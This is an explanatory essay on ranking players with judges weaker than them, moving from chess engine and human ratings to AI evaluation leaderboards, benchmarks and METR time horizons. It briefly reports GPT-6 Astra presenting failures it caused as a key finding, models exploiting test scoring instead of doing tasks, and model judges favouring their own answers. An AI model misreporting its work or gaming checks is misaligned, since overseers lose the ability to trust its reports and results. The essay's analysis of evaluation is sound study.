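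Part of the reason may be that the test counted a slower win as a mistake, although it doesn't change the result of a game. Random games also produce positions that good players rarely reach, and the programs searched ahead during real games but not in this test. Even so, programs within 10 rating points of perfect play had networks that were still far from choosing the best move in every position.

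### Rating chess players by their moves

Perfect play in chess is known only for endgames. Computer-calculated tables give the best play in every position with up to seven pieces, and Guy Haworth proposed using them to benchmark players. An early test showed that perfect play can be hard even with four pieces. According to Regan, Ken Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne in 1978 to win with king and queen against king and rook, with the program Belle defending from a table. With best play, capturing the rook takes at most 31 moves, and the rules allowed 50. Browne failed on his first attempt. After long study, he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

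For whole games, the judge has to be an engine that can be wrong. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used Rybka 3, the top engine on CCRL's list from 2007 to 2010, to evaluate up to 50 legal moves in each position at a search depth of 13 plies. They then built a model that predicts how likely a player of a given skill is to choose each move.

The model gives the best move a probability p₀ and every other move a smaller probability

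pᵢ = p₀^k, where k = e^((δᵢ/s)^c)

Here δᵢ is how much worse move i is than the best move, and all the probabilities add up to one. The numbers s and c describe the player. A smaller s means the player notices smaller differences between moves, and a larger c means the player avoids bad mistakes more reliably.

Differences count for less when one side is ahead, because Regan and Haworth found that people make larger errors in such positions. A half-pawn slip from a level position counts as 0.41, while the same slip from three pawns ahead counts as 0.13.

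They fitted s and c to games in which both players had ratings within about 10 points of 2700, 2600 and so on down to 1600. Each set contained at least 5,000 positions. They skipped the first eight moves, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. These are some of the results for games from 2006 to 2009:

| Players' Elo rating | Fitted s | Chose Rybka's first move | Average error, after scaling |
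|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

Suppose a position has only two reasonable moves, and one is about 0.65 pawns worse than the other, or 0.5 after scaling. The model predicts that a 2700 player finds the better move 86 percent of the time and a 1600 player 75 percent. Because this difference is small, it takes thousands of choices, not just one, to judge a player's strength fairly well.

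Because the judge stays the same, this method can compare players who never met. The fitted s for players rated 2600 was 0.089 in 2006–2009 and 0.087 in both 1991–1994 and 1976–1979. Players rated 2600 therefore made moves of about the same quality in all three periods, which is evidence against the common belief that human ratings have inflated.

Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, turned the fitted numbers into a single rating. They calculated the average error that a player with given values of s and c would make on a fixed set of positions, and fitted a straight line to the results for players rated 2200 to 2700:

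intrinsic performance rating = 3571 − 15,413 × expected error

An expected error of 0.0572, the figure for players rated 2700, gives a rating of 2689. Ratings for single events vary widely. Garry Kasparov's moves at the Linares tournament gave a rating of 2813 in 1993 and 2481 in 1994.

### Where the move scale ends

With an expected error of zero, the formula gives a rating of 3571. Regan and colleagues took this to mean that perfect play has a rating below 3600, at least as measured by Rybka 3 at this depth. The estimate comes from a line through six data points that span 500 rating points, extended by nearly 900 more. Even if the relation stays linear, the scatter of the six data points makes the estimate uncertain by more than 100 rating points either way.

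More seriously, zero error means only that Rybka rated none of the moves below its own first choice. Rybka's first choices would earn 3571 by definition, yet Regan and Haworth, relying on an estimate from its co-designer Larry Kaufman, thought that Rybka at this depth would play at 2650 to 2700. A stronger engine would lose points whenever it found a better move than Rybka's.

Regan later applied the method to engines, with margins of two standard errors:

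| Year | Engine | Event or opponent | Rating from moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | David Levy | 2120 ± 490 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | Long Beach tournament | 2780 ± 230 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 2850 ± 190 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 3160 ± 115 |
| 2011 | Junior | World Computer Chess Championship | 3065 ± 120 |
| 2015 | Jonny | World Computer Chess Championship | 2970 ± 110 |

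The early figures roughly agree with what people thought of these machines at the time. After 2005 the ratings stop rising, although the engines kept improving. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which an engine on a smartphone decisively beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster. He warns that the method probably stops distinguishing players somewhere below 3100 and "is really measuring similarity to" Rybka 3.

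### Whether a weaker engine can rank stronger players

In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the engine Crafty to compare world champions of different eras. They analysed 1,397 games from title matches, with more than 37,000 positions, at a depth of 12 plies. They started from the 12th move and left out positions where the game was already clearly decided. A player's score was the average difference between Crafty's evaluation of its own best move and its evaluation of the move the player made.

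José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first with an average loss of 0.101 pawns per move. Vladimir Kramnik had 0.106, Anatoly Karpov 0.128 and Kasparov 0.129. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first champion, came last with 0.230. Capablanca played the simplest positions, as measured by how much Crafty's choice of move changed as it searched deeper. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would do in equally complex positions, Kramnik moved ahead of Capablanca.

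Crafty's rating was about 2620, below that of many of the champions. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the method measured who played most like Crafty. The method would rank Crafty first and would tend to rank stronger engines in reverse order, because the stronger an engine is, the less it plays like Crafty. Riis gave two examples of moves that Crafty misjudged. It deducted 0.41 pawns for a rook sacrifice by Bobby Fischer against Bent Larsen that was the only clear win. It deducted more than two pawns for a bishop move by Kasparov against Nigel Short that Riis called crushing, and did not have the move among its top 20.

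Guid and Bratko answered with a simple calculation. Suppose that every position has one best move and ten inferior ones. Three players find the best move 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, and the judge finds it 70 percent of the time. All of them make their mistakes independently and at random. The judge credits a player who chooses the same move as it does, which happens when both are right or when both choose the same wrong move. For the best player this is

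0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 / 10 = 63.3%

The other two get 56.6 and 49.9 percent. The percentages are far too low, but the order is right, and the third player gains nothing from being as strong as the judge. The judge's mistakes only narrow the gaps between the players' scores, so it takes more positions to separate the players when the judge is weak.

The argument assumes that the players and the judge make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the third player and the judge are both wrong in 15 percent of positions, rather than the 9 percent expected by chance, and choose the same wrong move in 60 percent of those cases. Both are then right in 55 percent of positions and choose the same wrong move in another 9 percent, so the third player scores 64 percent, more than the best player.

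Riis's examples point to another way the ranking can fail. Suppose two players do equally well in the 70 percent of positions where the judge picks the best move. In the rest, the stronger player always finds the best move and gets no credit, while the weaker one sometimes plays the judge's wrong move and gets credit. The judge then ranks the weaker player higher, and testing more positions would only make the wrong order look more certain.

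To see whether this had happened with the champions, Guid and Bratko weakened the judge further by repeating the analysis with Crafty at every depth from 2 to 12 plies (*Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*). Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz kept the same ranks at every depth. In 100 random samples of 500 positions, Capablanca had the best score in 95 percent of the combinations of sample and depth. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) also concluded that a stronger program or a deeper search would probably not change the order of players whose scores differed significantly.

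In a follow-up analysis, three engines stronger than Crafty (Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3) all ranked Capablanca above a control group of other players, that group above Euwe, and Euwe above Steinitz. But the engines' rankings differed in closer cases. Crafty ranked Karpov above Kasparov at every search depth, Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov above Karpov, and Fischer did much better with Rybka 3 than with Crafty. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* also points out that the champions' order varied with search depth.

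A weaker judge can identify large differences, at least among players whose main fault is errors it can detect. Steinitz's average loss was more than twice Capablanca's, and an engine looking two plies ahead detected much of that difference. The checks are weaker evidence about the top places because all four engines search and evaluate positions in similar ways. They may share a bias towards Capablanca's style, which their agreement can't rule out.

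One could also compare players' moves with those of a much stronger engine. ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* describes how the computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot compared the moves in 26,000 games by world champions with those chosen by Stockfish running on a supercomputer, assuming that Stockfish's moves were almost perfect. That assumption is reasonable for ranking people, but the method doesn't help rank the best engines because no stronger engine exists to judge them.

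### Draws at the top of correspondence chess

If engines were close to perfect play, the rating gaps between them would have to shrink because there would be little left to improve. Correspondence chess offers some of the best evidence of how close they are. Players in International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) events may use engines, and the standard time limit is 50 days for every ten moves.

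Decisive games used to be common even in the final of the correspondence chess world championship. Marjan Šemrl won the title with six wins and ten draws, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. Aleksandr Dronov won it with only three wins and thirteen draws, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. In a candidates' section that began in 2017, one level below the final, the last-placed player still won one game and lost three, according to ICCF's *WCCC37CT03*.

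The 34th final began in December 2024. Tani (2026) told the federation's congress in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54 percent of the final's games had finished by August 2026, all of them drawn. The draw rate may be lower in the remaining games, since players can agree to a draw early but usually have to play out a win. A contributor to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no decisive games in the 33rd final, and 136 draws and one decisive game in the 2024 candidates' tournament. One player lost the decisive game through a blunder that was not among the engine's top five moves, so that player had probably overruled the engine or made a slip.

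Another contributor, tpr, concluded that the strongest correspondence players had reached perfect play. The results fit that claim, but the players may also be making small errors that don't lose the game, or drawing only because their opponents use similar engines and set them problems they can solve. Draws among these players don't show what would happen against a much stronger opponent.

### How draws limit ratings

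Regan uses draws to argue that chess ratings have a ceiling. If an engine can draw a share d of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one, it scores at least d/2. The Elo formula then limits how far above the engine any opponent can be:

| Share of games drawn against perfect play | Largest possible lead of perfect play |
|---|---|
| 2% | 798 |
| 10% | 512 |
| 50% | 191 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 99% | 3.5 |

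Regan and colleagues applied the first row to people. If a player rated 2800, such as Kramnik, could draw one game in fifty against perfect play, no opponent could be rated above about 3600. This is close to the 3571 they got from their formula for moves, but nobody has measured that draw rate. CCRL rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3792, which doesn't contradict the ceiling because CCRL uses a different rating scale.

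The same uncertainty applies to engines. If Stockfish could draw 99 percent of its games from the normal starting position against perfect play, it would be within 4 points of the maximum. If it could draw only 10 percent, perfect play could be as much as 512 points better. Regan adds that an engine might have to vary its moves at random, even choosing slightly worse ones, so that an opponent could not prepare for its weaknesses.

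A small rating gap also doesn't mean that two engines are nearly equal in skill. Suppose that engine A always loses half as much through its mistakes as engine B, and that a game is drawn unless one side ends up more than a pawn worse off than the other. Let each engine's total loss in a game vary around its average, with a standard deviation of half that average. If the difference between the two totals follows a normal distribution, the results are:

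| A's average loss, in pawns | B's average loss, in pawns | Draws | A's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24% | 232 |
| 1 | 2 | 46% | 174 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 81% | 64 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 1 |

In every row A is twice as accurate as B. The difference between their losses falls by a factor of eight, from 2 pawns to a quarter of a pawn, while the rating gap falls by a factor of about 180. In the last row, almost no mistakes are large enough to change a result, so a tester who saw only the ratings would think the engines identical. A judge who could see every small error would easily tell them apart.

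Those small errors hardly affect the score from the normal starting position. Riis pointed out that all moves that hold a draw are equally good against perfect play, and that the best one in practice depends on the opponent. In a position closer to the boundary between a draw and a win, the same errors would decide games.

This is why biased openings still separate engines, and they also give direct evidence of imperfect play. As tpr noted in the Lichess thread, two perfect players would always split a game pair, so an uneven pair means at least one engine made a mistake that changed a result. In TCEC's Season 28 final, 24 of the 50 pairs were uneven, or at least 22 without the two that included a loss on time. So the best engines of 2025 were still some way from perfect play in positions like these, even if they could draw nearly every game from the normal start.

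So the ceiling depends on the starting positions as well as the game. Regan suggests that Go may have a higher ceiling than chess, because each player makes over a hundred moves and a very small difference can decide who wins.

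## Comparing AI systems whose evaluators are weaker than they are

Chess testers can rank engines they could never beat because testing conditions are favourable. The rules determine the result of each game, so nobody has to judge who won, and testers can easily run more games. They can give both sides the same time and openings, and choose opponents from a varied pool. For parts of the scale, they also have an outside anchor, such as old games against people. Evaluators of general AI systems, such as language models, usually lack some of these conditions.

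### Games between language models

In 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena, where language models play games against one another. OpenAI's o3 won the eight-model chess knockout held for the launch. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* called the knockout an exhibition and said the actual rankings would come from more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. According to Chessdom, the first chess rankings used at least 40 matches per pair. If no games are drawn, 40 games between equal players measure the rating gap to within about 108 Elo points, and 100 games to within about 68.

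The software that runs games between engines only has to apply the rules, so the games can be used to compare players however strong they become.

In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) adds that a game gets harder as the competition improves. A fixed test doesn't, so a model can get full marks on it. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings on Game Arena. For the first list, the models had played from text alone, without tools or any check on their moves, so the ratings partly measured whether a model could keep track of the board.

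Game Arena also added poker and Werewolf, a conversation game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The rules determine who won, but a model wins by persuading other models, so its rating may not carry over to games against people. In poker, the luck of the deal adds noise. Testers can reduce it by dealing the same cards again with the seats exchanged, just as chess testers replay biased openings with the colors swapped.

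Equal conditions are harder to arrange than in chess, because one model may do far more computation per move than another. Game Arena's Werewolf table lists the average computing cost per game, so readers can at least see the difference.

A pool made up only of language models also has no outside anchor. *LLM Chess*, a separate leaderboard, anchors its ratings to the chess engine Dragon, whose adjustable levels have known ratings. It first rates a player that moves at random by playing it against Dragon, then uses this random player as an opponent for many of the models. *LLM Chess* warns that the resulting ratings still can't be compared with those from other pools. For the weakest models, the link to Dragon also depends on the accuracy of the random player's rating.

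### Forecasting contests

In a forecasting contest, forecasters give a probability for each question, and the organisers score the forecasts against what later happens. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. One forecaster says 70 percent and another says 90. If the event happens, they score 0.09 and 0.01, so the overconfident forecaster does better. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.81. On average the first scores 0.21 and the second 0.25. The organisers can compare the forecasters without knowing the true probability, but they need about 80 independent questions like this one before the difference exceeds its 95 percent margin of error.

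Engines can play 80 fast games in an afternoon, while forecasters may have to wait months for 80 answers, and nobody can rerun the events. Questions about related events also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs regular contests between AI bots and compares the best with professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and a team of ten professionals answered 99 of those questions as a benchmark for the top ten bots.

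If the organisers choose the ten best of many bots using the same questions as the comparison, some of the ten will be there partly through luck. In the spring, the organisers could have chosen them using the 198 questions that only the bots answered.

The professionals also give the results a reference point. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. Scores are only comparable between forecasters who faced similar questions, and they are meaningful beyond that group when it includes people whose ability we already understand.

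A tie with strong human forecasters can still be hard to interpret. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from the institute's own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters' results on these questions. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 13 of the 527 would seem to beat the price by luck if all of them were exactly as good as it.

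An AI forecaster, Cassi-2026-05-10, and the superforecasters' median came closest. But anyone who copies the market price ties with the market, so two forecasters can score equally on these questions without either adding any knowledge, much as two engines can draw by following the same opening book. This objection doesn't apply to questions without a market price.

### Rankings from human votes

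For most requests to language models, no rule or later event settles which answer was better. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, each visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site collected over two million votes in its first year, about as many as there are games on CCRL's Blitz list.

The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) warns that AI rankings can depend on the rating system's settings. Chatbot Arena once used Elo, which has a setting for how far each result moves a rating. At a setting of 32, one vote between equally rated models moves each rating by 16 points, and at 4 it moves each by 2. Fitting all the votes at once, as CCRL does with games, removes this problem but can't correct votes for the wrong answer.

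Suppose that model A gives the better answer to 60 percent of the requests that voters are able to judge. On harder requests A is always right and B always wrong, but voters can't tell, and 80 percent of them choose B because it writes more pleasantly. The measured gap then depends on how many requests are too hard for the voters:

| Requests too hard for voters | A's true lead in Elo | A's measured lead in Elo |
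|---|---|---|
| none | 70 | 70 |
| 10% | 100 | 42 |
| 30% | 164 | −14 |
| 60% | 288 | −100 |

With 10,000 votes, the margin of error is about 7 points in every row. In the third row, the wrong model leads by more than the margin of error, and the true value is 178 points away. A million votes would shrink the margin to less than a point around the same wrong figure. The example shows how a leaderboard could get worse as models improve, since voters would be unable to judge a growing share of the answers.

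The way a contest is run can also distort its ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Chatbot Arena for letting some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. The same kind of selection inflates ratings when a training program accepts only the versions that win.

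*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that many models had left the active pool without notice to their developers, and that these removals made the rankings less reliable. A model that leaves no longer links old and new competitors. An engine tester can keep a copy of Stockfish 10 and play it for decades, but a language model that runs only on its developer's computers can become unavailable for all future comparisons.

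### Models as judges

Evaluators can save time by asking a language model to choose the better answer, which makes it practical again to run many comparisons. But the model may share the contestants' weaknesses, or be one of the contestants. If a model compares its own answers with equally good ones from another model and chooses its own 60 percent of the time, it gains a lead of about 70 Elo points even though its answers are no better.

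Two models that favour AI work to the same degree might still rank other models correctly, but they would overrate those models relative to people. Human work is often the only outside reference point for such a ranking.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. People could grade the tasks by hand because they still did this work better than the models. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer.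 GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models, and a judge that made the same mistake would have accepted it.

### Tests as common opponents

Language models usually take tests instead of playing one another. Any one test is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many tests on one scale by using models that took more than one, so the tests link models as common opponents link players.

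The method gives each model an ability θ and each test a difficulty b and a slope a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If every test has the same slope, this is the Elo formula with the test in place of an opponent. One unit of ability at a slope of 1 corresponds to 174 Elo points. A test with a steeper slope separates models of nearly equal ability more sharply.

Suppose three models have taken two tests, both with a slope of 1:

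| Model | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | not taken |
| Middle | 95% | 50% |
| New | not taken | 88% |

The first test puts the middle model 1.95 units above the old one, and the second puts the new model 1.99 units above the middle one. The new model is therefore 3.94 units above the old one, or about 685 Elo points, although the two models never took the same test.

This calculation has the same weaknesses as a chain of matches. If the middle model had scored 97 percent on the first test instead of 95, the total estimated gap would be about 92 Elo points larger. The method also assumes that the middle model's lead carries over from one test to the next. If its developers had trained it for the first test, the lead could be specific to that test, just as a change to a chess engine can help it beat its predecessor but no other opponent.

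The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, uses the same approach. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a related index for mathematics, fitted to individual questions. That index sets Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, to match the main index. It needs two anchors because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave all the predictions unchanged. An Elo list needs only one because the number 400 in its formula already fixes the size of a point. Twenty points on the index is the gap between these two models, and it doesn't translate directly into odds or useful work.

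The scores have error bars too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A model's score can also move when the model hasn't changed. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166. New test results probably explain the change, just as new games between other engines can move an engine's rating.

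A system with a higher overall score can also score lower on a particular task. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, so the overall score would mislead a user choosing between them to write software.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A small rise in score on one test might reflect a much greater gain in ability than a large rise on another. This affects claims about the speed of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. If the index stretches or compresses differences at the top of its scale, that may account for part of the acceleration. Three of the four measures Epoch AI examined showed an acceleration, which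 makes this explanation less likely, but all three relied mainly on mathematics and programming.

### Human working time as an anchor

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them in a familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

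To measure this, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and times them on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish in two hours and eight hours, the length is four hours. Each model attempts each task six times, and software checks most of the results. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate, using task length as a game rating system uses an opponent's rating, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

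An automatic checking program can score AI systems more capable than itself, but unlike the rules of chess, it may have loopholes. METR therefore searches for runs in which a model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and people review the suspicious ones.

The hired professionals also start out knowing little about the project, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone familiar with the work. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks near its horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people from 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

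By early 2026 the best models were near the top of METR's scale. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers over a year of progress. The model had passed most of the tasks. METR had few very long ones, and for many of those it had only estimated how long humans would take. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

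Adding tasks changes the scale as well as extending it. METR expanded its task set by 34 percent for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and most of the changes in the estimates came from the new task set and random variation between runs. METR recalculated only 14 of the 33 earlier horizons, partly because some models were no longer available.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. But human time works as a unit only while people can reach the same result. If a model's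 program runs faster than any person's, no human time corresponds to it, and the unit fails much as a rating does after a match of 100 to 0.

Longer tasks are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

Tasks without a checkable answer again depend on the skill of the judge. Newsroom America reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff could judge the proposed evaluations because they design evaluations better than the models do. If models overtook them, the staff might have to use a proposed evaluation for months to find out how good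 it was.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also compared two models without a general scale. It randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The script's running time determines the result, so no judge has to be better than the models. The design resembles a time-odds match between engines, but it covers only one task, and the speed-up could be very different on another.

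How far time horizons apply outside METR's tasks is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with figures for work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap may come from errors in converting index scores into hours, and some from the difference between tidy test tasks and ordinary work. METR itself warns that models do worse on messier tasks and that horizons vary greatly between fields. The gap is a good reason not to treat a horizon as the length of job one can delegate to a model at work, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

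### When the answer key is wrong

A test with an answer key still depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the key. Suppose a model answers 49 of 50 difficult physics questions correctly, but the key is wrong on three of those 49. Graders who follow the key will mark those three answers wrong, so the model will score 46 and appear to have made four mistakes instead of one. A weaker model that repeated the errors in the key would get credit for them, just as a chess player can gain by choosing the same inferior move as the judge.

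Even a few errors in a test's answer key can hide most of the difference between strong models. Suppose one model answers 99 percent of questions correctly and another 95 percent, but the key is wrong for 4 percent of the questions. If correct answers to those questions are always marked as mistakes, the measured scores are about 95 and 91 percent. The second model makes five times as many mistakes as the first, but its measured error rate is less than twice as high. In Elo terms, the gap shrinks from 287 points to 107.

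Evaluators can correct for this if they know the ceiling, meaning the score a perfect model would get. For an index built from a programming test, Epoch AI subtracts the score expected from guessing from both the model's score and the ceiling, then divides the first result by the second. With a ceiling of 96 percent and no credit for guessing, the scores in the example return to 99 and 95. But someone has to identify the faulty questions to find the ceiling.

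Rechecking only the answers marked wrong also biases the results, because it can raise a model's score but never lower it. It misses questions where the model and the answer key made the same error. A fair review would also include a random sample of the answers marked right. Faults are common enough to justify the work. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

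### Whether a ranking is enough for safety decisions

Some safety decisions depend on comparing models. If a new model is no more capable than one that millions of people have used for a year without serious harm, that is evidence that releasing it would add little danger. A ranking can also show how much time people have to prepare. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Defenders can use that time to repair software before similar abilities become freely available.

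Rankings also need fewer assumptions than absolute measures. Lewis doubts that benchmarks can measure the size of an improvement but accepts that they usually put models in the right order. Because two models often fail the same tasks, testers can compare them more precisely than they can place either on an absolute scale. Absolute thresholds can therefore be hard to apply. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which would not have shown whether a safety rule requiring extra precautions above 24 hours applied.

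But many decisions depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with other models. A company may need to know whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or do damage online without human help. All the models in a pool could gain these abilities in the same year without any change in their ranking. Lewis notes that for some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. The same reasoning applies to some dangerous abilities, which even the lowest-ranked model could have.

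Relative comparisons can also let risk build up. Suppose a company approves each new model if it is rated at most 20 points above the last. After ten releases, the total gain could be 200 points, even though no single step looked alarming. Comparing every model with the same early version would show the total gain, but not whether it was too large.

Epoch's work tasks show why an absolute standard is useful in addition to a ranking. Hong and colleagues gave the leading models 65 percent in October, but every output would have had to be rejected or revised if an employee had submitted it. A rise from 60 to 65 percent might change the ranking while a person still had to do the same work. Once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, Epoch partly automated that step and removed the task from the test.

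For dangerous abilities, a ranking can help evaluators decide which model to examine first, but approving a release requires a test of the ability itself. A model's failure on that test is reassuring only if the evaluators gave it suitable tools and enough computing time. If the model passes every test, they know only that its ability is at least as high as the hardest test can measure, and they need a harder one to find the limit.
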